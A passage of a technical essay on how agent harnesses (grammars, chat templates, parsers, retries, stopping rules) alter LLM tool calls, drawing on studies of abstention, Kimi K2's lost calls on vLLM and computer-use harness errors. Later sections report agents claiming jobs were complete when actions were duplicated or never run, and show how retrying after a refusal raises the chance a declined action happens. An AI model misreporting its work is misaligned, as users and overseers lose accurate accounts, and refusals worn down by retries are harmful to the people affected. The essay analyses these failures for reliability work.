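The fix was to run the model twice. In the first pass, it could use its tools and had no schema to follow. In the second, the harness removed the tools, added the tool results to the context and enforced the schema. Tool use rose from 0% to 100%, with five to eight calls per session, and all the final answers were still valid JSON. This approach requires at least one extra model call and a longer input. The reported success rate of 100% counts every session in which the agent called a tool and returned valid JSON, whether or not its analysis was right.

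All six models used their tools when the software let them, so the configuration, not the weights, caused the missing calls. But the configuration did not force the models to invent search results, because the schema had text fields where they could have written that they were unable to search.

### Losing the option to do nothing

In the example with tools A and B, the grammar made it impossible for the model to abstain. The obvious remedy is to add "None" to the allowed answers. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Janghoon Lee, 2026) tested whether a grammar makes models abstain less even when it includes "None".

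The test used 200 requests, each in two versions. One offered ten tools including the right one. The other offered ten unsuitable tools, so the correct answer was "None". Three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, answered every item in English and in Korean.

A grammar controls both which words an answer may contain and where it ends, so comparing results with and without one would mix two effects. Lee therefore used three conditions with identical prompts. In the first, the model could write freely for up to 256 tokens. In the second, the software stopped it at the end of the first line. In the third, the model was again limited to one line, and the grammar allowed only the ten tool names and "None". With five random seeds at temperature 0, this came to 36,000 requests.

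| Model and language | Correct abstention: free | One line | Grammar | Correct tool: free | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, English | 65.0% | 59.0% | 35.5% | 26.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Korean | 64.0% | 44.0% | 63.5% | 18.5% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, English | 77.0% | 74.5% | 50.5% | 33.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Korean | 73.0% | 61.5% | 48.5% | 30.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, English | 57.0% | 57.0% | 48.2% | 12.9% | 72.5% |
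| Qwen3-4B, Korean | 58.2% | 57.7% | 59.7% | 6.0% | 68.7% |

Compared with free writing, the grammar clearly reduced correct abstention in four of the six rows and clearly raised it in none. The largest drop was 29.5 percentage points, for the smallest model in English. For the same model in Korean, stopping the answer after one line lowered correct abstention by 20.0 points, but adding the grammar raised it by 19.5, so the net loss was only 0.5 points.

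Lee then looked at what the grammar had brought back. Across all six rows, it turned 698 wrong answers from the one-line condition into correct abstentions. Of those, 545 had contained no readable answer at all, and none had been a correct decision that the scoring rule rejected. So the grammar mostly replaced garbled text with a legible "None", and there is little sign that it helped the models judge when to abstain. It also did more harm than good. The table implies that it broke about 1,180 abstentions that had been correct in the one-line condition. (Both totals count repeated runs of the same requests, so they cover fewer distinct cases.)

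A model can stop answering "None" even when the grammar still allows it. At temperature 0, if "None" had been the most probable first token, it would have remained so under the grammar. The lost abstentions therefore probably began with other words, as in "The answer is None". Suppose the model gives 0.5 to "The", 0.3 to the name of a tool and 0.2 to "None". Once the software blocks "The", the tool's name becomes the most probable token, at 0.6.

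Lee's measurements partly support this explanation. On average, the grammar blocked at least 37% to 75% of the probability on the first token, depending on the model and language. In the two larger models, abstentions were more likely to be lost when the grammar blocked more of that probability. The smallest model showed no clear relationship.

The grammar also made the models 10 to 63 points better than free writing at choosing a tool when they needed one. Qwen3-4B, whose free answers often named several tools and so counted as wrong, gained the most. Averaged over both kinds of request, accuracy rose by 7.7 points, so a developer who looked only at the average would turn the grammar on. That may be sensible for a router whose worst mistake is an unnecessary weather lookup, but not for an agent that can delete files.

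Even small models don't all show this effect. Lee, Song and colleagues restricted four models to a list of tool names plus "None" on the same benchmark. Correct abstention fell from 83.6% to 60.9% for Qwen2.5-3B and hardly changed for Qwen2.5-7B, but it rose from 43.6% to 72.3% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 53.5% to 66.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. They had no one-line condition, so some of the gains may come from repairing unreadable output. Janghoon Lee's models also received the prompts as plain text, without their usual chat template, and ran on a single serving program. Neither study shows how much abstention a large current model would lose.

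Models also differ widely in how often they abstain from calling a tool. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested three models on requests that none of the available functions could handle. Qwen3-8B correctly made no call in 91.5% of cases, Llama 3.1 8B in 79.0% and Mistral 7B in 46.0%. An unnecessary tool call is therefore weak evidence of a faulty output grammar unless the same model abstains when the grammar is disabled.

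### Does enforcing a format make models less accurate?

Researchers disagree about whether constrained decoding also makes models worse at solving problems. Three studies from 2026 reached apparently conflicting answers.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick concluded that most of the loss in accuracy comes from asking for a format rather than enforcing it. They gave six open-weight models mathematics problems, science questions and logic puzzles, and compared free-form answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it as well lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed one when the prompt only asked for the format. Letting the model solve the problem first and then reformat the answer recovered most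 of the loss.

Three of the four closed models in the study lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format. But one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, did very badly when the software enforced some formats. Its accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 59.4 points in XML.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcement does no harm and often helps, provided that the prompt asks for the same format that the software enforces. Their argument includes a proof. Let $Z_t$ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $t$ along the path to the correct answer $Y^*$. Each step divides by $Z_t$, so the probability of the correct answer becomes

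$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. No $Z_t$ can be greater than 1, so the division can only raise the probability of the correct answer or leave it unchanged. The proof assumes that the grammar allows the correct answer and that the model's reasoning before the answer is the same in both cases.

The paper's experiments are consistent with the proof. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 90.9% when the software enforced the JSON format that the prompt had requested. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy rose from 0% to 86.7%. Its gain came from formatting rather than better arithmetic, since without enforcement the scoring program accepted the format of only 0.2% of its answers. The program rejected even correct JSON if the model had wrapped it in code-block markers. Qwen3.5-9B, which nearly always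 followed the format without enforcement, gained only 0.7 points.

Some constraints also contained information about the answer. In another task, models had to join the last letters of four names. When Llama 3 8B reasoned freely before answering, it scored 53.6% with only JSON enforced. It scored 71.0% when the answer also had to be exactly four letters, because the software could then rule out answers of the wrong length.

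Using 200 GSM8K problems and five seeds, Verma found the reverse of the first study. Enforcing a format sometimes had large effects, while asking for one had small effects.

| Model | Free answer | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Cost of enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 1.2 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% | 4.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% | 25.3 points |

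The figure for gpt-oss-20b is noisy. Other settings can easily distort such comparisons too. In the first version of the experiment, an error caused Qwen3-8B to score 27.2% on free answers, far below its usual 92% or so. Verma found that the model's thinking mode was on and that it was running out of tokens before it reached an answer.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies score malformed answers. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer in the wrong format as a failure, so enforcement raises the score whenever it makes a correct answer readable. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick try to recover the answer from malformed output, so a model that solves the problem but omits a brace can get full marks without enforcement. This leaves little room for enforcement to improve the score. Strict scoring is right for a harness that rejects malformed output, while lenient scoring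 is better for finding out whether the model could solve the problem.

The studies also differ in what they hold fixed. The proof compares answers that follow the same reasoning, but a grammar can also change the reasoning. If the software enforces JSON from the first token, the model has to reason inside a JSON field, or may have no room to reason at all. Nguyen and colleagues accept that their proof does not settle what happens then. Such a change in reasoning could explain Llama's 25.3-point loss, although the scores alone are not enough to confirm it.

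The extra 1.6 points in the first study is an average over many combinations, some of which did much worse. SmolLM3-3B, for example, lost 11.9 points on mathematics when the prompt requested JSON and 22.8 when the software also enforced it. A loss of 25 points for one model is therefore compatible with a low average. The three studies are consistent with the explanation that enforcement helps when a model knows the answer but formats it badly, and hurts when the grammar interferes with the model's reasoning or excludes the right answer. How often each happens depends on the model, the schema and the scoring.

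None of this shows that enforcement is safe for tool calls. As Janghoon Lee points out, *The Format Tax* warns against applying its results to function calling, where a grammar can determine which answers a model can give, not just how it writes them. The proof doesn't establish safety either, because it covers only the probability of the correct answer. In the example with `remove_folder` and `ask_user`, suppose the right action is to ask the user. Its probability is 10% with or without the grammar, so accuracy does not change, as the proof predicts. But without the grammar, 89.1% of the calls name a tool that does not exist, and a harness that rejects unknown tools would not act on them. The grammar turns those calls into requests to delete a folder.

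The same effect appears in a milder form in Verma's tests of tool calls. Enforcing a schema raised the share of Qwen3-8B's calls in a valid format from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. If both figures cover the same calls, the share that were valid but wrong rose from 32.5% to 42.5%. Without the schema, a strict parser would have rejected many of those calls before they ran.

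## Kimi K2's lost tool calls: the chat template and the parser

A parser can also discard calls that the harness should have run. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, has a good reputation for tool use, but when an engineer ran it on vLLM 0.11.0, most of its tool calls were lost. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how the engineer found three faults in how Moonshot's code interacted with vLLM's.

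### 1,286 calls on one service, 218 on another

The engineer used the *K2 Vendor Verifier*, a test that Moonshot AI wrote for companies that host its models. It sends a service 4,000 requests, counts the responses that end in a tool call, and checks whether each call fits the schema of the available tools. It doesn't run the tools, so a call can be valid and still be the wrong one.

On Moonshot's own service, 1,286 responses ended in a tool call, and every call was valid. On vLLM, only 248 did, and 218 of those calls were valid, about 17% of Moonshot's total. Most of the missing calls came back as ordinary text. Someone testing only the vLLM version could easily have concluded that Kimi K2 was reluctant to use tools.

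Normally a developer sends vLLM a list of messages, and vLLM applies the chat template. The engineer instead applied the template separately and sent the finished text to a lower-level interface, and most of the failures went away. The weights had not changed, so the fault was in the software around them. (The lower-level interface also skips the tool-call parser, so this experiment alone could not clear the parser. The text that vLLM had been building was better evidence, because its ending was missing.)

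### Two errors in the model's input

Kimi's template has a setting called `add_generation_prompt`, which adds the markers that open the assistant's turn. vLLM dropped this setting without showing an error. As a security measure, vLLM passes a template only the arguments that the template's code lists by name, and Kimi's code accepted this one through `**kwargs`, Python's catch-all for extra arguments. The model's input therefore ended after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation in plain text instead of replying.

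Each program followed its own rules, so tests of either one alone might well have missed the problem. Moonshot fixed it by listing the argument by name. The engineer also proposed a change to let vLLM pass standard template arguments through the catch-all.

The other input error affected only conversations that already contained a tool call. When a model calls a tool without writing anything else, the text of its message is an empty string, `''`. vLLM, which converts messages to a standard form, turned this string into `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]`, a list containing one empty piece of text. Kimi's template handled only strings, so it inserted the list into the conversation as literal text, as if the assistant had written it. Agents often call tools without comment, so a long job could accumulate many of these fragments, while a test that asks one question per conversation would never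 produce any. Moonshot fixed the error by changing the template to accept both forms.

Both errors changed what the model read, so the plain-text replies that followed were not the model's own behaviour as defined earlier.

### A call discarded over a missing prefix

Kimi K2 labels each tool call with an ID of the form `functions.name:index`, such as `functions.search:2`. To find the tool's name, vLLM's parser split the ID at the full stop, took the second piece (`search:2`) and kept the part before the colon. But sometimes the model wrote only `search:2`. Without a full stop there was no second piece, so the code raised an error and vLLM discarded the whole call, including its arguments. This fault changed what the software did with the model's output, so the search the model had proposed never ran.

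The short ID came partly from the model's input. Moonshot's engineers explained that Kimi K2 tends to copy the style of earlier IDs in a conversation, and some of the test conversations contained short ones. Moonshot AI says its own API had generated those short IDs. That API renames all old IDs before the model reads them, so short IDs do no harm there, but other services received the test conversations without this renaming. Moonshot has since added the prefix to the IDs in the test conversations and advises other services to rename IDs too.

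The engineer found that correcting the two input errors also made short IDs much rarer, so the faults overlapped. Because the vLLM post gives no count after each repair, the 1,068 missing calls cannot be divided among the faults.

### What remained after the repairs

| Measure | Moonshot's service | vLLM before | vLLM after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses ending in a tool call | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
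| Valid calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
| Invalid calls | 0 | 30 | 318 |
| Schema accuracy (valid share of calls) | 100% | 87.9% | 76.0% |
| F1 (agreement with Moonshot's service) | not given | not given | 83.57% |

The post's prose gives slightly different results, 971 valid calls and 316 invalid ones. These total 1,287 rather than 1,325, so they probably come from another run.

Schema accuracy fell from 87.9% to 76.0% even though the number of valid calls more than quadrupled. A developer who tracked only schema accuracy would have thought the repairs had made tool calling worse.

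The F1 score measures whether two services call a tool on the same requests. It treats Moonshot's responses as the right answers and combines two percentages:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of vLLM's calls made on requests where Moonshot's service also called a tool (81.96%), and $R$ is the share of Moonshot's calls that vLLM matched (85.24%). These percentages imply that both services called a tool on about 1,086 requests, vLLM alone on about 239, and Moonshot's alone on about 188.

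Some of this disagreement comes from random sampling, because the test ran at a temperature of 0.6. When Moonshot ran its own service several times, the F1 score averaged 84% and fell as low as 82.71%. By this measure, vLLM's results now matched those of Moonshot's service about as closely as the service's own results matched each other from run to run.

The 318 invalid calls were a separate problem. The engineer found that the model sometimes called tools that the current request did not offer, such as an image generator named `img_gen` that had appeared earlier in the conversation. The post does not give the number of invalid calls that were of this kind. Moonshot's service prevents such calls with the Enforcer, its constrained-decoding component.

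The fault was at least partly the model's. Kimi K2 still called tools it did not have after its input was repaired, and software on Moonshot's service had hidden the problem. Results for other companies also suggest that the model was partly at fault. In Moonshot's tests of November 15, 2025, seven of 16 services produced only valid calls from this version of Kimi K2, while on six others, including vLLM, 72% to 76% of calls were valid. Those six probably ran the model without software that enforces valid calls. If so, about a quarter of the model's unassisted calls on this test are invalid. The rate could be much lower in conversations that never mention a missing tool.

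Moonshot's perfect score is therefore weak evidence about the model, since the Enforcer leaves it little chance to make an invalid call. The score also doesn't show that the calls were right, because the Enforcer can turn a call meant for `img_gen` into a call to another tool, as in the earlier example with `remove_folder`. Where the available tools can do damage, rejecting an invalid call and returning an error message would be safer.

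A service can also produce valid calls at the wrong times. The hosting company Groq produced only valid calls, but its F1 score was 69.52%, below the 80% that Moonshot considers acceptable. In a test of a related model, Kimi K2 Thinking, Chutes's service ended 3,657 of 4,000 responses with a tool call, compared with 1,958 on Moonshot's service. Moonshot does not explain the difference. An agent on Chutes would have called a tool for many requests that the same model on Moonshot's service would have answered in words or with a question.

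### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

In 2026, Moonshot replaced this test with a broader set, released alongside Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had been reporting strange benchmark scores since the release of K2 Thinking, and that misused decoding parameters accounted for "a significant portion" of them. Moonshot's API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode, and it checks that the developer's software sends back the model's earlier reasoning. Anyone who runs the open weights can still change the temperature.

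Other differences were harder to trace. On one benchmark, Moonshot found a stark gap between its own API and another company's, and further testing showed that such gaps were widespread. The new verifier has six checks, which it chose to expose particular kinds of fault:

| Check | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Whether the service enforces limits on temperature, top-p and other settings |
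| OCRBench | Basic image handling, in a five-minute test |
| MMMU Pro | How the service prepares varied images for the model |
| AIME 2025 | Long answers to mathematics problems, which can reveal bugs in stored calculations or damage from compressing the weights |
| K2VV ToolCall | When the model calls tools, and whether the calls fit the schema |
| SWE-Bench | Complete coding jobs |

A service must pass the pre-verification check before moving on to the others. The full set of checks takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 chips each, so a hosting company could reasonably run it before each major release. Moonshot has published everything except the coding check, which depends on a sandbox.

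Moonshot AI wants its checks to help users tell "model capability defects" from "engineering implementation deviations", but they can do this only partly. The tool-call check treats Moonshot's own service as correct, so it misses any fault that a company's service shares with Moonshot's. It also marks a company wrong for correctly calling a tool when Moonshot's service failed to call one. Moonshot also competes with the companies it tests. Its newsletter *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) promoted the official API alongside the latest results. But half of the original test set is public, along with Moonshot's responses to it, so a company that doubts its score can rerun much of the test.

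### Newer models, similar faults

vLLM can now enforce tool schemas for more models, but it does not always do so by default. With the usual setting, which lets the model decide whether to call a tool, vLLM's manual explains that the software enforces a schema only if the developer marks at least one tool as `strict`. Otherwise the model writes freely and the parser looks for calls in the text. Moonshot's API has the opposite default. According to Moonshot AI's documentation, it holds a call's arguments to the schema unless the developer turns this off. The same request to the same model can therefore have different protection on the two services, without any visible difference in the developer's code.

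Enforcement did help in one test. *feat: update xgrammar==0.2.0* (Seven-Streams, 2026), a change that vLLM adopted in May, reports that enforcement raised the share of Qwen3.6-35B's calls that fit the schema from 91.3% to 100%, and the share of correct calls from 81.6% to 90.8%. The gap between the two shares, which should roughly equal the share of valid but wrong calls, stayed at nine or ten points, whereas it grew in Verma's earlier test of the smaller Qwen3-8B. The Seven-Streams test used simple requests that each called for one function, so it provides little evidence about abstention.

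Enforcement can also require a format that the parser can't read. Kimi models write tool calls with their own markers. *fix: route Kimi forced tools through native parser* (alexeldeib, May 2026) reports that when a developer forced Kimi K2.6 to call a tool, vLLM steered the model towards ordinary JSON instead. The parser for Kimi's markers could then miss the call, and the agent would do nothing even if the template and the model were both working correctly.

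The opposite failure, an unwanted tool call, is more worrying. alexeldeib also recorded six failures on WandB, which hosts the model. In three of them, the request set `tool_choice` to "none", which forbids tool calls, but the response contained one anyway. A harness that runs every call it receives would have run these, even though the developer had switched tools off. The prompt may not have mentioned the ban. According to vLLM's manual, the software by default still includes the tool descriptions in the prompt when the setting is "none". If WandB's service did the same, the prompt contained a question about the weather and a description of a weather tool, so calling the tool was a reasonable response.

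vLLM's documentation describes a smaller flaw in the parser for the newer Kimi K3. K3 puts each argument between an opening and a closing marker. If the argument contains the same characters as the closing marker, the parser treats them as the marker and cuts the argument short. The model's vocabulary has special tokens for the markers, but the parser reads the output after it has been converted to text, where special tokens and ordinary characters look the same. An agent that saves a page about Kimi's tool-call format could therefore write an incomplete file, even if the model had copied every word.

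### Correct clicks, wrong actions

A correctly parsed request can still go wrong when the harness carries it out. This is easy to test in computer-use agents, which look at screenshots and reply with mouse and keyboard actions. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) built a small desktop program that records every key press and mouse event it receives, so they could compare those events with the agent's requests.

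They first sent fixed actions to the virtual computer without a model. With a setup based on PyAutoGUI, a common program for simulating mouse and keyboard input, 11 of the 94 supported actions failed. Accented letters vanished, and a request to type `<` produced `>`. In a terminal, that error would turn `sort < names.txt`, which prints the file's lines in order, into `sort > names.txt`, which empties the file. After corrections, all 94 actions worked in each of five repetitions.

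They then gave models short instructions, such as to click a coloured square, and compared each model's response with the action that followed. If the response was wrong, they counted a model error. If the response was right but the harness translated it wrongly, they counted a harness error. They found several of the latter:

| Harness | Model's request | What the harness did |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Scroll down by five clicks of the wheel | Scrolled up by 600 |
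| Gemini | Press F5 or Page Down | Typed the name of the key as text |
| Qwen3.5 | Middle-click the target | Nothing |
| Qwen3.5 | Ctrl-click the target | Released Ctrl before clicking |
| Qwen3.5 | Move the pointer, then scroll or drag | Carried out only the first tool call |

In the scrolling case, the Gemini harness reversed the scroll direction and treated a distance in pixels as a number of wheel clicks. All six scroll-direction tests failed before the correction and passed afterwards. One model described a triple-click but requested a double-click, which Aggarwal and colleagues counted as a model error rather than a harness error.

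The Ctrl-click error could reverse the effect of a sensible plan. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete every file in a folder except one. The agent selects all the files, Ctrl-clicks the one to keep in order to deselect it, and presses Delete. If the harness releases Ctrl too early, the click selects only that file, and the agent deletes the file the user wanted to keep. A careful agent might notice the wrong selection in the next screenshot, but an agent that sends several actions at once would not see a screenshot until the file was gone. The tests show that these errors occur, but they don't measure how often the errors cause an agent to fail or do damage.

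### Tool calls saved as file names

The software can also turn a tool call into a different kind of action. In *When Tool Call JSON Leaks Onto Your Filesystem*, the blogger Wu Long describes a bug report about OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The account is second-hand, so its diagnosis should be treated with some caution. According to Long, a user gave web searches to a sub-agent running Kimi K2.5, which OpenClaw reached through two other companies, OpenRouter and DeepInfra. The user's workspace filled with files and folders whose names were pieces of tool calls, such as `.functions.write:8` followed by `{"path": "`.

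Wu Long identifies three failures. The model wrote malformed output, the parser passed on the fragments instead of rejecting them, and the file-writing tool accepted them as paths. The last two are convincing if the account is accurate, because a file-writing tool should not accept a path full of JSON punctuation.

The evidence against the model is weaker. Apart from the stray full stop at the start, `functions.write:8` followed by a JSON object is what a normal Kimi call looks like without its markers. The model may have written a correct call, and one of the services between it and the user may have removed the markers. Only the raw tokens from DeepInfra's server could show whether this happened, and the file names the user found had already passed through at least three companies' software.

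## Retries, stopping rules and silent repair of tool calls

When a model writes a malformed tool call, the harness can reject it and prompt the model again, or repair it and continue. Repair saves time, but it hides the mistake from the user. If developers also train a model in a harness that repairs its calls, training won't penalize the mistake, and it may become a habit.

### Invented fields in Pi's edit tool

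A possible example comes from Pi, one of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined. Its edit tool takes a list of replacements, each with two fields, `oldText` and `newText`. Ronacher (2026) reported in *Better Models* that two newer Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes added fields that the tool does not have, such as `requireUnique`, `in_file` or `cost`. Pi rejected these calls and prompted the model to retry. In the rejected calls that Ronacher inspected, the edit itself was correct to the byte. Neither older Claude models nor the OpenAI Codex models he tried had this problem.

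A single request to edit a file never triggered the failures. Ronacher saw them only after another user, Petr Baudis, shared transcripts of longer sessions. When Ronacher continued Baudis's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the rate. Ronacher does not say how many runs he made, and results from one user's session can't show how common the problem is.

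The failures stopped when Ronacher turned on strict mode, which guarantees that a call fits the tool's schema. Without strict mode, Claude may leave out required fields or write a number as text, according to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*. The fix does not reveal the cause, because strict mode probably works by constrained decoding, which would block an invented field regardless of why the model was likely to produce it. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* attributes invented parameters to "over-generation without strict mode", which does not explain why newer models would invent them more often than older ones.

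### Could a forgiving harness teach the habit?

Ronacher's hypothesis is that newer Claude models learned to edit files in Claude Code or something very similar. He examined Claude Code's compressed code and found that it accepts alternative field names, converts values of the wrong type, repairs broken characters and deletes unknown fields, mostly without reporting the changes.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. If the harness deletes a stray field from an edit call, the edit succeeds and earns the same reward as a perfect call, so training does little to discourage stray fields. This could explain why a model keeps adding them, but not how it starts.

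Ronacher has a second guess, which would explain why the made-up field names vary so much. Claude Code's edit tool has an optional field, `replace_all`, after the old and new text. A model trained with this tool may tend to add another field at the same point in Pi's tool. Pi's tool has no such field, so the model would generate a plausible name each time.

This second guess does not depend on silent repair, because familiarity with a different tool might be enough to cause the failures. But familiarity does not always have this effect. Willison (2026), in *4th July 2026*, notes that OpenAI has also described training its models on its own editing tool, and Ronacher found no similar failures in the Codex models. Anthropic has not published enough about its training to settle the question. A direct test would be to train two copies of an open model on the same tasks, one in a harness that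 deletes unknown fields and one in a harness that rejects them, and then compare their calls in Pi.

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a related effect, in which a model trained in only one harness comes to depend on that harness's format, and parsing failures rise significantly when the format changes. The developers trained their coding model in several harnesses, including Claude Code. To prevent this effect, they varied the tool names, argument conventions and output formats. They also penalised failed tool calls, which they identified by an error marker from the harness. A call that the harness had silently repaired would presumably have no marker and so go unpenalised, as Ronacher's hypothesis requires.

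*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) measured how much one trained model depended on its harness. While that model was learning to fix software, a second model kept revising the first one's tools and hooks, which are small programs that run at set points in the agent's loop. Removing these tools and hooks after training lowered the trained model's success rate by up to 7.7 percentage points. Some of that drop may come from losing useful tools, so it doesn't show that the model had learned bad habits.

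The invented fields count as the model's own behaviour under the definition used earlier, because the weights make them likely even when the input is correct. But if Ronacher is right, they originated in a harness that Pi's users were not running. They would go unnoticed in Claude Code but cause repeated errors in Pi.

Silent repair can also cause harm directly. Suppose a model adds `dry_run: true` to a deletion command to preview which files it would remove, but the tool has no such option. A strict harness would reject the call, but one that discards unknown fields would run the command and delete the files.

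### Asking again after a refusal

Rejecting a call and asking again is usually harmless when the only problem is a stray field. It is riskier when the harness also treats a refusal as a failed output. Suppose a model declines a request 95% of the time, and the harness allows up to five attempts. If $r$ is the probability of declining and $k$ is the number of attempts, the chance that the model goes ahead at least once is

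$$1 - r^k = 1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.226$$

The retry rule raises the chance of the action from 5% to 22.6%, even though the model and request are unchanged. With 14 attempts, the chance would exceed 50%. If the log keeps only the final attempt, the model will appear to have taken the action on the first attempt.

Like the earlier formula for bad draws, this one assumes the attempts are independent, which they may not be. If the model always declines the same 95 of 100 requests and always accepts the other 5, retries change nothing. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran 868 simulated jobs twice and recorded whether the agent accidentally repeated an action. The two runs agreed in 96% of cases, compared with roughly 60% expected by chance. Larsen's unstable refusals show that some requests do get different answers on different attempts, so the effect of retries depends on the request.

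A retry can also make a refusal less likely by changing the prompt. *MathlibPR* (2026), a benchmark about proposed changes to a mathematics library, sends a model's reply back if it isn't valid JSON, along with the error and an instruction to return only the required object. That is sensible there because models have little reason to refuse. In an agent, the same rule would treat "I won't delete these files" as invalid JSON, and the new prompt would require a format that may not allow a refusal.

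Retries can multiply when several layers of software each have their own limit. If one layer allows five attempts and the layer above it repeats the whole process five times, the model can get up to 25 attempts. In the example, that raises the chance of the action to 72.3%. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) includes this problem in a checklist of 30 decisions that a harness has to make, and Joshi found that his own harness failed the item on retry limits.

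The same arithmetic makes retries valuable when the harness has a good test for success. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) gave models up to 50 attempts at each programming problem and chose among the programs that passed the visible tests. For one coding model, four attempts gave 83% of the improvement from 50 attempts and took 1.35 times as long as a single attempt. If a harness instead accepts any reply other than a refusal, retries select for compliance rather than working code.

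### Actions that happen twice

A retry can also repeat an action that has already been completed. When an agent sends a request to a server and gets no answer, the server may have completed the request before the connection failed. If the request was to send an email, retrying it would then send a second one.

Programmers call an action *idempotent* if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent, but adding a comment to it is not. To make actions like adding a comment safe to retry, the software can attach a unique label, called an *idempotency key*, to each intended action. The server then carries out the action only once per key, however many times the request arrives.

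Li tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on simulated office work such as announcing a software release and billing customers. The simulator introduced faults at chosen moments and kept a record of what had really happened. For the six strongest models, the share of runs with a duplicated action depended heavily on the fault:

| What happened to the first request | Runs with a duplicate |
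|---|---|
| It succeeded, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| It succeeded, but the server reported an error | 8% |
| It was still on its way when the agent gave up waiting | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

These models did well when the reply was lost because they usually checked whether the action had happened before repeating it. Two weaker models duplicated the action in 18% of those cases.

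Checking fails when the first request is still pending. Suppose an agent's request to open a ticket times out, but the server will carry it out 90 seconds later. After 20 seconds, the agent finds no ticket and sends a second request, so two tickets are eventually opened. Better reasoning could not have prevented this, because the agent saw the same thing it would have seen if the first request had been lost. Waiting helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, even a rule that waited an hour completed only 84% of jobs without a duplicate.

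Li also ran some of the models in GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI, and the choice of harness made almost no difference. But adding a layer that automatically repeated failed requests up to three times, as many standard software libraries do, lowered the share of jobs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. This layer acts before the model sees the error, so even a careful model can't check before the request is repeated.

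Agents rarely noticed the result. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, they reported that the job was complete. A user who reads only the agent's report would not know that a customer had received two invoices.

When Li changed the simulated services so that every action accepted a key, agents nearly always used one, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent sent its first request without a key or used a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one. Li suggests that the harness should assign one key to each intended action and reuse it for every retry.

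*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the action's type and contents, and a block of time. A retry that falls in the next block could get a new key and repeat the action.

Li chose when the faults occurred, so these percentages do not measure how often agents duplicate actions in ordinary use. Retrying is also sometimes necessary. When the first request had truly failed, agents could complete the job only by sending the request again, and they completed 99% of these jobs.

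### Runs that end before the work is done

A harness also needs a rule for when a job is over. The simplest one Joshi describes ends the turn when a reply contains no tool call. This works if the model calls a tool in every reply until the job is done. But if the model writes "I'll delete the folder now" and leaves the call for its next message, the harness stops before that message and marks the job as complete.

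Users of the open-source agent OpenClaw ran into this problem in 2026. OpenClaw's *GPT-5.5 / Codex agentic parity* acknowledges that these models "could stop after planning instead of doing the work". ThisIsJeron's *openclaw-codex-watchdog* describes a plugin for a related problem, in which GPT-5.4 sometimes replied as if it had done the work without calling any tools. The plugin replaces such replies with a warning. Its developer later switched it to monitoring mode and expected to retire it, because GPT-5.5 was behaving better.

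The stopping rule is more at fault when the model promises to act than when it falsely reports completed work, since the model might have made the promised call if the harness had run it once more. Li's minimal harness, for example, responds to a message without a tool call by prompting the model to continue or finish. Such a prompt might also get the work done after a false report, but the false statement would already be in the model's output.

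In *Orchestrating with GPT 5.5*, Neas recommends a guard that checks for promises of action in runs with no tool calls. It counts calls over the whole run because a final message without a call is normal once the work is finished. But it would miss an agent that makes a call to list the files in a folder, promises to sort them, and stops.

The problem may be becoming less common. Arize, which sells tools for testing AI systems, expected to reproduce it easily with GPT-4o. It tried three models under three stopping rules on 13 tasks, or 117 runs in total, and detected a false finish in only two, both with GPT-4o. In each case, the harness detected that the message ended with a promise and prompted the model to continue, and the model finished the work. Under the other two stopping rules, the harness did not check for such endings, so it may have missed some.

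Arize's first results also contained a false alarm. Claude appeared to fail on two of the longest tasks, but these had 10 to 15 parts and the harness had a limit of 15 rounds. The failures disappeared once Arize adjusted the tasks to leave more room.

Stopping a run early usually makes the agent's behaviour incorrect rather than unsafe. It could be unsafe if, for example, the agent has switched off a firewall to install an update and the run ends right after the agent says it will switch the firewall back on.

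### Which failed runs should a benchmark repeat?

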